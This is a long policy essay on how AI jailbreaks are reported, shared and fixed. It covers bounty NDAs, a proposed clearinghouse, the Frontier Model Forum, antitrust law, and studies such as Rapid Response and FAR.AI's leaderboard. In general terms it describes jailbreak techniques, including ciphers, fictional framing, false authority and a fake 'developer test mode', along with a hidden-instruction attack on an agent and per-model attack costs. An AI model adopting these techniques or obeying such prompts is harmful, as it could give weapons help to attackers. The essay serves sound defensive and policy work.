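If a universal jailbreak becomes public before the developer has blocked it, some people would use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that some secrecy is necessary, and Barton-Cooper has never published his own prompt. He gave it to the developers he could reach, and offers further details on request to affected developers and government AI safety institutes.

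A jailbreak can also remain dangerous after one company fixes it, because the same prompt may still work on other companies' models or on downloaded copies. So there is a good case for keeping the full text of a strong jailbreak secret for years, far longer than a software embargo lasts.

Permanent secrecy about everything else is harder to defend. The most serious problem is that the other affected companies may not find out about the jailbreak. Anthropic or OpenAI could tell them, and both belong to an industry body with an agreement for sharing such information, but the finder can't make sure they do. Governments may not find out either, because the NDAs make no exception for them, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They add that secrecy protects the companies' reputations, since outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks have been reported to a company or how long it took to fix them.

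Different people can also find similar jailbreaks independently. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny developed one similar to Barton-Cooper's and posted it publicly. An NDA on Barton-Cooper's jailbreak would have delayed the warning to any company that Barton-Cooper was not allowed to contact, without preventing Pliny's discovery.

Some capable people refuse to sign an NDA. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, most reactions to the GPT-5.5 bounty were critical, and one commenter who worked on closely related topics thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many good testers stay away, but those who do have few other options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish their findings on X. Anthropic has warned that a researcher without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

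Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which an NDA would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also tell governments and any other company whose models were affected.

A general description of a simple jailbreak can be almost as useful as the prompt. Anyone who heard that the bookshop's chatbot will name the murderer in a fictional scene could write their own version in a minute. A description of a complicated jailbreak with several interacting parts reveals much less. The agreed level of detail would therefore have to depend on the jailbreak, and someone would have to decide it case by case. The compromise is still better than the current terms, because the number of jailbreaks and the time each took to fix are always safe to publish.

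### What safe-harbour promises cover

Researchers also want a safe-harbour promise, because trying to extract weapons instructions from a chatbot violates its developer's usage policy, whatever the researcher's intent.

In its May 2026 security bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules, which include avoiding harm to its systems, going no further than necessary to prove the flaw, and not demanding payment as a condition of disclosure. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. The same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so a researcher who emails one to the address it gives can't be sure that the promise applies. HackerOne has a field for whether a company's policy offers a safe harbour specifically for AI research. Anthropic's is blank, though perhaps only because nobody filled it in.

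Even where the promise applies, it covers only legal action by Anthropic. It does not mention account bans, which are a more likely penalty and could end a researcher's work on Claude. It also can't bind a prosecutor or another company, so someone who tests the same jailbreak on five companies' models needs a promise from each. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes that contain such promises.

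Members of Anthropic's biology bounty are better protected in practice because the company gives them free access to a version of its latest model for authorised attacks. To get this access, they must accept the NDA. A researcher who wants to warn several companies may therefore have to choose between clear permission to test and the freedom to tell others.

### The proposed clearinghouse

Under the clearinghouse plan that Barton-Cooper and Gleave published in August 2026, a researcher would deal with one independent organisation instead of five companies. The organisation would check researchers' identities and have them sign a narrower NDA. Outside specialists would verify answers that looked dangerous, and the leading developers would help design the grading scale. When the embargo ended, the researcher would receive a bounty and public credit. The published statistics would cover how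 many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long each fix took.

This would have solved most of Barton-Cooper's difficulties in 2025. He would have known where to send his report, all the companies would have heard on the same day, and someone else would have decided when and how much to publish. The single NDA would also remove the conflict between the two biology bounties, if OpenAI and Anthropic accepted it in place of their own.

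Some features would create new problems. Identity checks would keep out impostors looking for working jailbreaks, but would also discourage people who fear a lawsuit or a ban, unless the companies promised safe harbour. The organisation would also host shared data for training classifiers and might hold jailbreaks that still worked on several companies' models, which would make it a very attractive target for thieves. The reporting site FLARE-AI avoids this risk by storing nothing by default, but can't coordinate fixes in the same way.

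Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the participating companies to pay for the bounties, but they do not say who would pay for the staff, specialists and secure storage. If the companies paid for those too, the organisation would depend on the companies whose failures it was grading. A fixed annual fee would reduce this conflict of interest, since no company could save money by having fewer jailbreaks confirmed. Companies that refused to join could still benefit without paying, because the organisation could hardly withhold warnings about jailbreaks without putting the public at risk. Government funding would avoid both problems but would expose the organisation to political disputes like the one over Fable 5.

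Getting companies to act would be harder than paying for the organisation. CERT/CC can threaten to publish a software flaw when a deadline passes, but a clearinghouse could not credibly threaten to publish a working biological-weapons jailbreak. It could still announce that a named company had received a serious report and done nothing. This would embarrass the company without helping attackers much, though it would tell them which model to try.

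The statistics are meant to apply the same kind of pressure over a longer period, but simple counts of jailbreaks could mislead. A company that paid well for jailbreaks would attract more testers and so would look worse than a company that nobody tested. Comparing how long each company took to fix confirmed jailbreaks would be fairer, because that depends much less on how many people were looking for them.

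Existing public grades put little pressure on companies to handle jailbreak reports well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks and Google does not. The category covers much more than jailbreak reports, so a company could ignore such reports entirely without an obvious effect on its grade.

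Companies may have a legal reason to ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks, because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. As evidence that the industry worries about liability, they note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company left a jailbreak report unanswered because of it. Understaffing would explain xAI's automated reply equally well. Liability could also encourage companies to act on reports, since a company shown to have ignored a warning would look worse in court than one that had fixed the problem.

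Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that each developer could promise to join a shared severity scale if its competitors do. Companies are reluctant to go first because a developer that publishes its jailbreak record alone risks bad press that its rivals avoid. A conditional promise removes that disadvantage and is easy to make. It would probably persuade OpenAI and Anthropic more easily than it would persuade companies that don't yet accept jailbreak reports through a proper channel, which are the ones a researcher in Barton-Cooper's position most needs help with.

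## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

A researcher who has signed a bounty's non-disclosure agreement depends on the company to warn its competitors. Six American companies have agreed on a way to do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* list.

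In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. They had already tried sharing information informally, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. After Anthropic published several ways of jailbreaking models and OpenAI published reports on misuse, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

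### What the members can share

In its public accounts the Forum does not describe any particular item that changed hands, so the examples here are only illustrations.

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper's prompt would qualify.
- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission. A member might share the network addresses behind a pool of fraudulent accounts.
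- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale. A member might warn the others that its newest model had helped testers through a difficult step in making a pathogen.

The agreement covers serious dangers to public safety and national security, such as CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A jailbreak that only gets the bookshop's chatbot to name the murderer would not qualify. Storm-2139's methods for making sexual images might not have qualified either, although the stolen accounts could have counted as a threat.

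Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, told Congress in June that the agreement was voluntary, so each member decides whether to share an item (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If a shared item fits one of the categories, it passes confidentially through legal and technical systems that the Forum built, and the Forum tries to involve the teams that work on the relevant defences.

Recipients may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, including training a model to close a known safety gap, improving defences against known attacks, and testing. Marketing is not on the list, so a company could not properly use a rival's weakness it learned about this way in a sales pitch.

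The Forum does not explain in its announcement or later updates whether every member receives every shared item, whether recipients learn which company sent it, or whether they have to report back. A company would probably share a jailbreak more readily if its rivals could not tell which company's model it worked on.

### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information in the agreed categories, including "jailbreak repositories". Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* is the clearest public evidence that leading developers share jailbreaks with one another. The FLARE-AI researchers had found little sign of such sharing, but outsiders would be unlikely to see much of it if it happened through a confidential channel.

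A collection of jailbreaks is mainly useful because a recipient can run all of them against its own model, see which ones transfer, and train its classifiers on those.

The Forum did not disclose how many jailbreaks the members shared, how many worked on a second company's model, or how long warnings took to arrive, and it did not name any fix that resulted. In the update, it said the sharing supported companies' "efforts to improve" safety. By May the Forum was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it still gave no example. It also said that the sharing had helped it develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity.

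Publishing totals and typical delays would be as safe here as for the bounties, and governments could then see how often the companies use the channel.

Barton-Cooper's jailbreak is the nearest thing to an outside test of the channel. He began reporting it six months after the companies signed the agreement, but when he later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, made by Forum member Google, it was still partly vulnerable. Nobody may have passed the jailbreak to Google through the Forum, or Google may have received it and not managed to fix it completely.

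### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. The GTG-1002 espionage case illustrates the differences.

When Anthropic mapped the operation and banned the accounts, it was doing incident response, which means containing and recovering from an incident, mostly with the company's own staff and under time pressure.

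Anthropic also notified the authorities. The Forum uses the term "incident reporting" to mean formally notifying a government body after a defined kind of event. A law usually requires this, but a company can also do it voluntarily.

Information sharing is continuous, every participant can give and receive information, and its purpose is to prevent the next incident. Anthropic would have been sharing information in this sense if it had told OpenAI and Google how the operators divided their attacks into harmless-looking tasks, so that both could search for the same pattern.

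The Forum's main worry is that rules for one activity, such as mandatory reporting, will damage another, such as voluntary sharing. Suppose a law required companies to report every serious jailbreak within days of confirming it, and a message to the Forum counted as confirmation. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to finish investigating before sending the message, which would delay the warning to other members. The Forum therefore wants legal duties to cover clearly defined incidents, with near misses and early warnings going through voluntary channels.

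The companies that fund the Forum would make the reports, so they benefit from narrow definitions in any case. The argument about delayed warnings is still good, but it is a better reason to protect what companies tell each other than to keep near misses from governments. Governments can currently learn of near misses only if a company volunteers the information.

### Who is outside the agreement

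The Forum had the same six members in June 2026 as when they signed the agreement. In November it published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, and *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes supportive statements from five of the six. Meta did not supply one, but that is no evidence that it has left the Forum.

SpaceXAI is the most prominent American developer that is not a member of the Forum. Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members either. No startups or smaller companies belong to it, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

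In April 2025, a CERT/CC notice named eight companies as vulnerable to Inception, five of which belonged to the Forum. The other three, DeepSeek, Mistral and X, would have heard nothing through the agreement even if the five members had immediately told one another everything.

In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and it was still working on this in May. SpaceXAI should be fairly simple to include. DeepSeek and Moonshot would be much harder to include, because Anthropic accuses both of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, and a collection of working jailbreaks might help them do more of it. But the public would benefit if those companies got warnings too, because someone who wants help with a weapon can use whichever model is easiest to jailbreak. A neutral body such as CERT/CC, which has contacted DeepSeek,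 is better placed than the Forum to send them.

### Why a company would warn a rival

Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and Gemini, and fixes Claude. Considered as a single commercial decision, staying silent looks better than telling Google. Sharing the jailbreak would reveal that Claude was vulnerable and let Google fix Gemini without the expense of finding the problem, while Gemini might otherwise do worse in the next public comparison.

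The companies deal with one another repeatedly, however, so next month Google may have the warning that Anthropic needs. They also share some of the consequences of a disaster. If a terrorist used one company's chatbot to build a weapon, legislators would probably impose stricter rules on all of them.

Reciprocity works best when every member has something to contribute. Anthropic and OpenAI may supply more jailbreaks than they receive because, unlike Google and Meta, they pay outsiders for some of them. Google can offer other information, including what its Mandiant investigators learn from victims of break-ins. The Forum publishes no record of contributions, so a member that received information without sharing any might annoy the other five but would face no public criticism.

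Sharing also adds to the written records that a plaintiff could use against the sender, and a recipient that fails to act can no longer claim it didn't know about the problem. The Forum acknowledges in its May brief that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" when participants fear penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage.

### Sharing against the copying of models

These obstacles are smaller for distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported in April that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI later warned the Forum about the July campaign.

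Each of the three developers loses money if a competitor outside the group copies its model, and warning the other two does little to help them win its customers. The warning is also likely to be useful to them. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same technique against Claude, so a pattern that one developer spots may well appear in another's logs.

Whether this fits the agreement's purpose is debatable. Fraudulent accounts easily count as "threats", but recipients may use shared information only for safety and security, and protecting a lead over competitors is a commercial aim. Meserole argued before Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the model openly, anyone can misuse it. This is a real safety concern that also coincides with the members' commercial interests.

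The companies have published far more detail about copying than about shared jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given counts of suspicious users or accounts, while the only public detail about shared jailbreaks is the phrase "jailbreak repositories". The companies can therefore release useful statistics about attacks when they want to. The difference in what they publish doesn't prove that members share more about copying in private. They have a reason to publicise copying because they want governments to act against it, whereas figures on jailbreaks would embarrass them.

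Even against copying, cooperation has limits. Just Security describes the response to distillation as uncoordinated and blames the companies' fear of antitrust law.

### What competition law allows

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts judge many collaborations under the "rule of reason", by examining their actual effects on competition. Passing on a jailbreak reveals little about prices or business plans, so it should be fairly safe legally. Developers take a greater legal risk if they discuss what an unreleased model can do, agree to cut off the same customers, or agree to delay new models until everyone has fixed a flaw.

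The Forum says its systems ensure compliance with antitrust law. But 15 months after the agreement, Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control rules. He also wanted to know when the public could demand to see information that companies had volunteered to the government.

A company can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an opinion on a planned collaboration. Just Security objects that the answer often takes months, which is too slow for urgent collaboration. The delay would be a serious problem if companies had to ask about each jailbreak, but a single opinion on the Forum's standing rules could be worth the wait.

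Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a different remedy on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would set out how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, a company that was sued could defend itself by proving it acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the conduct, and price-fixing would remain illegal. Because the company would carry the burden of proof, a cautious lawyer might still advise against sharing.

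The bill has not come to a vote, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

AI companies have complicated the politics by also asking for a much broader exemption, which would let them agree to slow down development. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration's view appears in the headline of another Law360 article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The narrow bill on sharing could lose support because it resembles the broader request.

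Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption even for a coordinated slowdown, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. Another warned that, under a Supreme Court precedent, safety benefits arguably cannot excuse harm to competition. That would be a serious problem for an agreement to delay new models, but much less of one for exchanging jailbreaks, which does little harm to competition. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

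### The cybersecurity model and the missing AI centre

Other industries have shared warnings about cyberattacks for years through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. A bank that learns which network address an attacker is using can report it to its sector's centre, and other banks can block the address within minutes. AI developers can share and block the addresses of fraudulent accounts in the same way. Responding to a jailbreak takes more work, because each recipient has to test it on its own model and perhaps retrain a classifier.

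Companies that share cyber threats also have firmer legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them share signs of an attack and defensive measures with each other and the government. It protects them from certain lawsuits and, according to the news site ArcaMax, from antitrust liability. The law is well suited to sharing a stolen key or an attacker's address, but not to sharing a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, since nobody has broken into a computer.

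The protection is also unreliable. The law lapsed temporarily in September 2025, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, found that some companies promised to keep sharing while others would not say whether they would. Congress has since relied on short extensions. The current one expires on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre dedicated to AI, the AI-ISAC. The plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The centre could reach many more companies than the Forum does. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described the centre's status as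 an "ongoing policy dialogue". He knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), and no later announcement indicates that the centre has opened.

Some who would have to work with the AI-ISAC doubt that it is necessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centres, and Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. IT-ISAC and Meserole both run channels that a new centre might displace. Using existing channels would probably be faster, given how long the AI-ISAC has taken, but they would need to admit more AI developers to do the same job.

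In July 2026 the government also formed a group through which AI developers and essential services exchange information about software flaws that AI has found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That is a different task from sharing jailbreaks. In October President Trump announced a task force on AI security. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported a month later that CISA was still not part of it. On 12 November the task force discussed standards for how AI developers share cybersecurity information but adopted no rule.

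## Tests of how quickly jailbreaks can be blocked

Warning a company about a jailbreak helps only if the company can block it before many people use it. Researchers have tested how few examples a developer needs to block a new technique, and how hard attackers then have to work to get past the improved defences. Companies have published much less about how many days they take to deal with real reports.

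### The Rapid Response experiment

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest new defences within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers expect new jailbreaks to get through, watch for them, and block each one quickly. They tested whether a developer could block a jailbreak after seeing only a handful of successful attacks.

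The researchers picked six published attack methods, including ciphers, hiding a request inside another task, and gradually steering a conversation towards a forbidden subject. For each method, they set aside a variant that they did not use to train the defence. For ciphers, they trained the defence on messages in two simple codes and later tested it on messages in Morse code.

Peng and colleagues started with as few as one successful example of each jailbreak method. They asked a language model to summarise how the example worked and then write 1,000 imitations per method for other harmful requests. They trained the defence on these imitations and ordinary messages from ChatGPT users, then attacked it again with new requests.

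The best of the five defences tested was a retrained safety classifier that checked each message before it reached the main model. With one example per jailbreak method, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for variants it had seen and by 93.6% for unseen ones, averaged over three models. These are relative reductions, so a jailbreak that used to work half the time would now work about once in 500 attempts if the classifier had seen that variant, and about once in 31 if it had not. Automatically written text-matching rules also worked well on seen variants, but much less well on unseen ones.

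When the team retrained the classifier on only the original examples, repeated many times, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average. With all the imitations, the average fell to about 1.3%.

The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless messages than before, but this was an easy test of false positives. Peng and colleagues had set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals at their original level, which partly explains why the increase was small. They also acknowledge that training on messages from the same collection probably helped. Moderation tools had already removed inappropriate content from that collection, so it presumably contained few questions from the users a stricter classifier is most likely to block by mistake, such as biologists studying pathogens or security engineers testing exploits.

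The researchers counted examples rather than hours, so despite its name the experiment did not measure speed. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. In practice, a developer may learn of one weeks late and then has to test the new classifier before releasing it. Peng and colleagues also point out that the approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges. If a single answer can cause serious harm, a block added after that answer comes too late to prevent it.

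### Repeated rounds with real attackers

Peng and colleagues chose the unseen variants in advance, but a real attacker would notice what the new classifier blocked and try something else. Piet and colleagues' later work on weekly retraining has the same limitation.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) adapted its attacks when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated rounds in which the institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, only some of which led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. Others identified mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its products, which let harmful content in or out without any classifier checking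 it. Retraining the classifiers on imitations of the attacks would not have fixed those mistakes.

OpenAI also kept a set of the universal jailbreaks the institute had found and used them to evaluate its monitoring systems. According to OpenAI, by the end of the tests, finding another universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. The institute could continue because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests. An attacker without a large supply of accounts would probably have been banned before finding one.

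This is better evidence than the 2024 experiment provided that repeated repairs make a deployed system harder to break. It does not show how fast each repair was, because OpenAI gave no dates for individual reports. The testers also had help that criminals and most outside researchers don't get, including access to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors.

### How long the best defences have held

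In January 2026 Anthropic reported the strongest result so far for a defence tested by human attackers. CNAS quotes the company's figures of over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. Testers found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one.

The following month UK AISI introduced an automated attack that works without access to a model's internals. CNAS considers that the attack made jailbreaks easier to find. In April the institute took less than six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

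Two defences can be compared properly only if the same people attack both in the same way, so these two figures do not show that Anthropic's defence was hundreds of times stronger than OpenAI's. The 1,700 hours are a total across many sessions and included 198,000 attempts, or nearly two a minute, so many of the attempts must have been quick or automated. The six hours were spent by a specialist team that had worked closely with OpenAI the year before.

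Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, expects attacks to keep getting more complex because, in his experience, attackers have found more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. A record such as Anthropic's therefore shows how a defence performed against the methods available at the time.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four companies' models in July 2026. The team broke jailbreaks down into 67 components, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and forums (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The components include fictional framings, false claims of authority, encodings, and fixed follow-up messages. The team assembled 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

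The test used 72 requests in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests were plainly malicious, and half were technical questions with no stated purpose, which specialists had checked for innocent uses. To save money, the team first tried each combination on a few requests and ran the full set only for combinations that did well. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

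| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are estimates of what an attacker would spend using FAR.AI's own tools and choosing combinations blindly. For cyberattacks alone, the estimate for Grok 4.5 was only $24. Someone with experience would pay much less, since more than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok even though the expert had not tailored them to any particular model.

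Three automated scorers judged the answers. When Timm and colleagues compared them with human judgements on 600 examples, the scorers rarely counted a failure as a success but missed 24% of the real jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and a count of zero is slightly less reassuring than it looks. No plausible scoring error would change the ranking, though, because the gap is between hundreds of jailbreaks and none. The reasoning settings didn't put Grok and Gemini at a disadvantage either, because the team ran both at their highest reasoning level, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

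FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that every weakness it found belongs to a known class with an existing defence. If so, SpaceXAI and Google could block most of these attacks without new research, though it might take them longer than a week. FAR.AI attributes the best results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. A company can respond to a report by retraining its classifiers, but if it has none, it has to build them first.

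### Why a model that held can still be broken

The FAR.AI team also tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June and found no universal jailbreak. UK AISI had found one in April. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak in the meantime, but the testers also used different methods, which alone could explain the different results.

FAR.AI decided on all its prompts beforehand. It excluded attacks that try something, observe the refusal, adjust and try again, although Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. They cost too much to run across thousands of combinations. FAR.AI's Gleave explained on a podcast that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

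The tests also covered only chats, not tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Much of the danger in cyberattacks comes from such tasks. A report of a universal cyber jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore not contradict FAR.AI's result, especially if the attackers had adapted their prompts as they went. FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum for this reason. Passing it rules out only cheap attacks of the kinds FAR.AI tried, though failing it is strong evidence that a model is easy to jailbreak.

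### Four meanings of "time to fix"

A company that says it fixed a jailbreak in two days could mean several things. Suppose that on Monday morning a customer tells the bookshop about the Morse-code message that gets its chatbot to name the murderer. By that evening the shop has blocked that message. On Thursday it finishes retraining its classifier, and the trick fails in other codes too. Two weeks later an outside tester tries and fails to get around the repair. In spring the shop moves to a newer chatbot and checks that the trick fails there as well. The shop could honestly give its time to fix as one day, three days, two and a half weeks or several months.

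The first block is the easiest to achieve and is usually the weakest evidence of safety. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked widely shared prompts word for word, so they kept each prompt's underlying trick and wrote new text around it. Hundreds of the resulting attacks worked on Grok and Gemini.

Blocking variants of a reported jailbreak is more useful than blocking only the original, but how useful depends on which variants the developer tested. In the Rapid Response experiment, the share of attacks that still got through was 16 times higher for unseen variants than for seen ones. A company that tests its fix only on imitations of the reported jailbreak will overestimate how well the fix works.

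Having outsiders confirm the fix guards against this, because they choose their own variants to test. But it takes longer, and the developer has to give them access. US government researchers confirmed Anthropic's June fix to Fable 5.

The last meaning, coverage of later models, matters because developers replace their models every few months. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak still partly worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Google had blocked it on an earlier model, Google could truthfully have recorded a quick fix while its customers were using a vulnerable product.

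The fastest repair that OpenAI has described took one business day, but the attack it addressed was not a typical jailbreak. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a way to take over a user's session with ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The attack combined two ordinary software flaws with hidden instructions to the agent, and it worked about half the time. It needed every one of these parts, so repairing one of the software flaws could have been enough to stop it, whereas a jailbreak usually has no single part that a developer can fix to block it.

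Anyone who publishes fix times, as the proposed clearinghouse would, has to choose one of these meanings and apply it to every company. The most useful measure for comparison would be the time until an outsider confirms that variants are blocked. If the clock stopped at the first block, companies that simply add the reported text to a blocklist would get the best scores. The publisher also needs a rule for when the clock starts. Deadlines for fixing software flaws usually run from the day the vendor learns of the flaw, which is fair to the vendor but leaves out the time when attackers may already have been using it.

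### When old jailbreaks come back

A jailbreak that a developer has blocked can start working again after a later change. Programmers call the return of a fixed fault a regression. A new model goes through its own safety training, which may not include the examples that taught its predecessor to refuse a particular trick. Some classifiers also depend on the model they protect. The probe in Fable 5's cyber defence reads the model's internal activations, which mean something different in another model, so Anthropic has to train a new probe for each model. Even without a new model, a developer that loosens a classifier to reduce false positives may let an old jailbreak through.

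A new model will not necessarily resist jailbreaks better because it is more capable. Davies compared models' scores on a demanding science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition. The capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

Progress can be uneven between versions of a model, as it was with Grok. Using the expert's combinations, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, so testing only biology would have wrongly suggested that all the jailbreaks had been fixed.

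Software developers usually keep a test for every fault they fix and run all the tests before each release. AI developers can do the same with old jailbreaks, and OpenAI's set from UK AISI served a similar purpose. The tests need to include variants as well as the original prompts, or a developer could pass them by blocking only the old text. The collection is dangerous if it leaks, but a developer that deletes its old jailbreaks can't check whether they work again.

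DeepSeek apparently missed a jailbreak that was easy to find. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, took a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried it unchanged on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It worked on every harmful request in the test, all of which the model had refused when asked directly. The jailbreak falsely describes the model as being in an unrestricted test mode for developers, an idea that had been circulating since early 2023. Finding and testing it took about 15 minutes.

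Two other attacks the team developed each worked on 99.6% of the requests, and the slower one took two and a half hours to prepare. The jailbroken model remained almost as good at biology, chemistry and programming as before. FAR.AI made use of this for the July leaderboard by having a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro write many of the harmful requests for testing other companies' models.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

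DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a block on its own servers would affect only people who use those servers. Downloaded copies work without an internet connection, so DeepSeek can't change them, see what people ask them, or ban their users.

Classifiers don't solve this problem, because they are separate programs that anyone with a copy of the model can leave out. According to the summary of Davies's talk, models with published weights are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

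Struppek and colleagues therefore warn that once somebody shares a jailbreak for such a model, people can misuse it indefinitely. FAR.AI usually reports patchable weaknesses to developers and shares the rest more widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls between the two cases because the team ran its attacks through DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have screened requests with a classifier.

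For a model with published weights, the useful deadline for fixing jailbreaks is the release date. The developer can test the model against every known jailbreak before release and delay publication if too many work. After release, "time to fix" applies only to hosted versions.

### Results for current models

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since FAR.AI's July tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives November 2026 results for several of them. Its chemical and biological tests measure the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards.

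| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These percentages are low for a single attempt, but persistent attackers can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer may ban the account before the 24th. One success is also far less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak. The figures aren't comparable to FAR.AI's costs, so they can't be used to judge whether Gemini has become harder to break since July.

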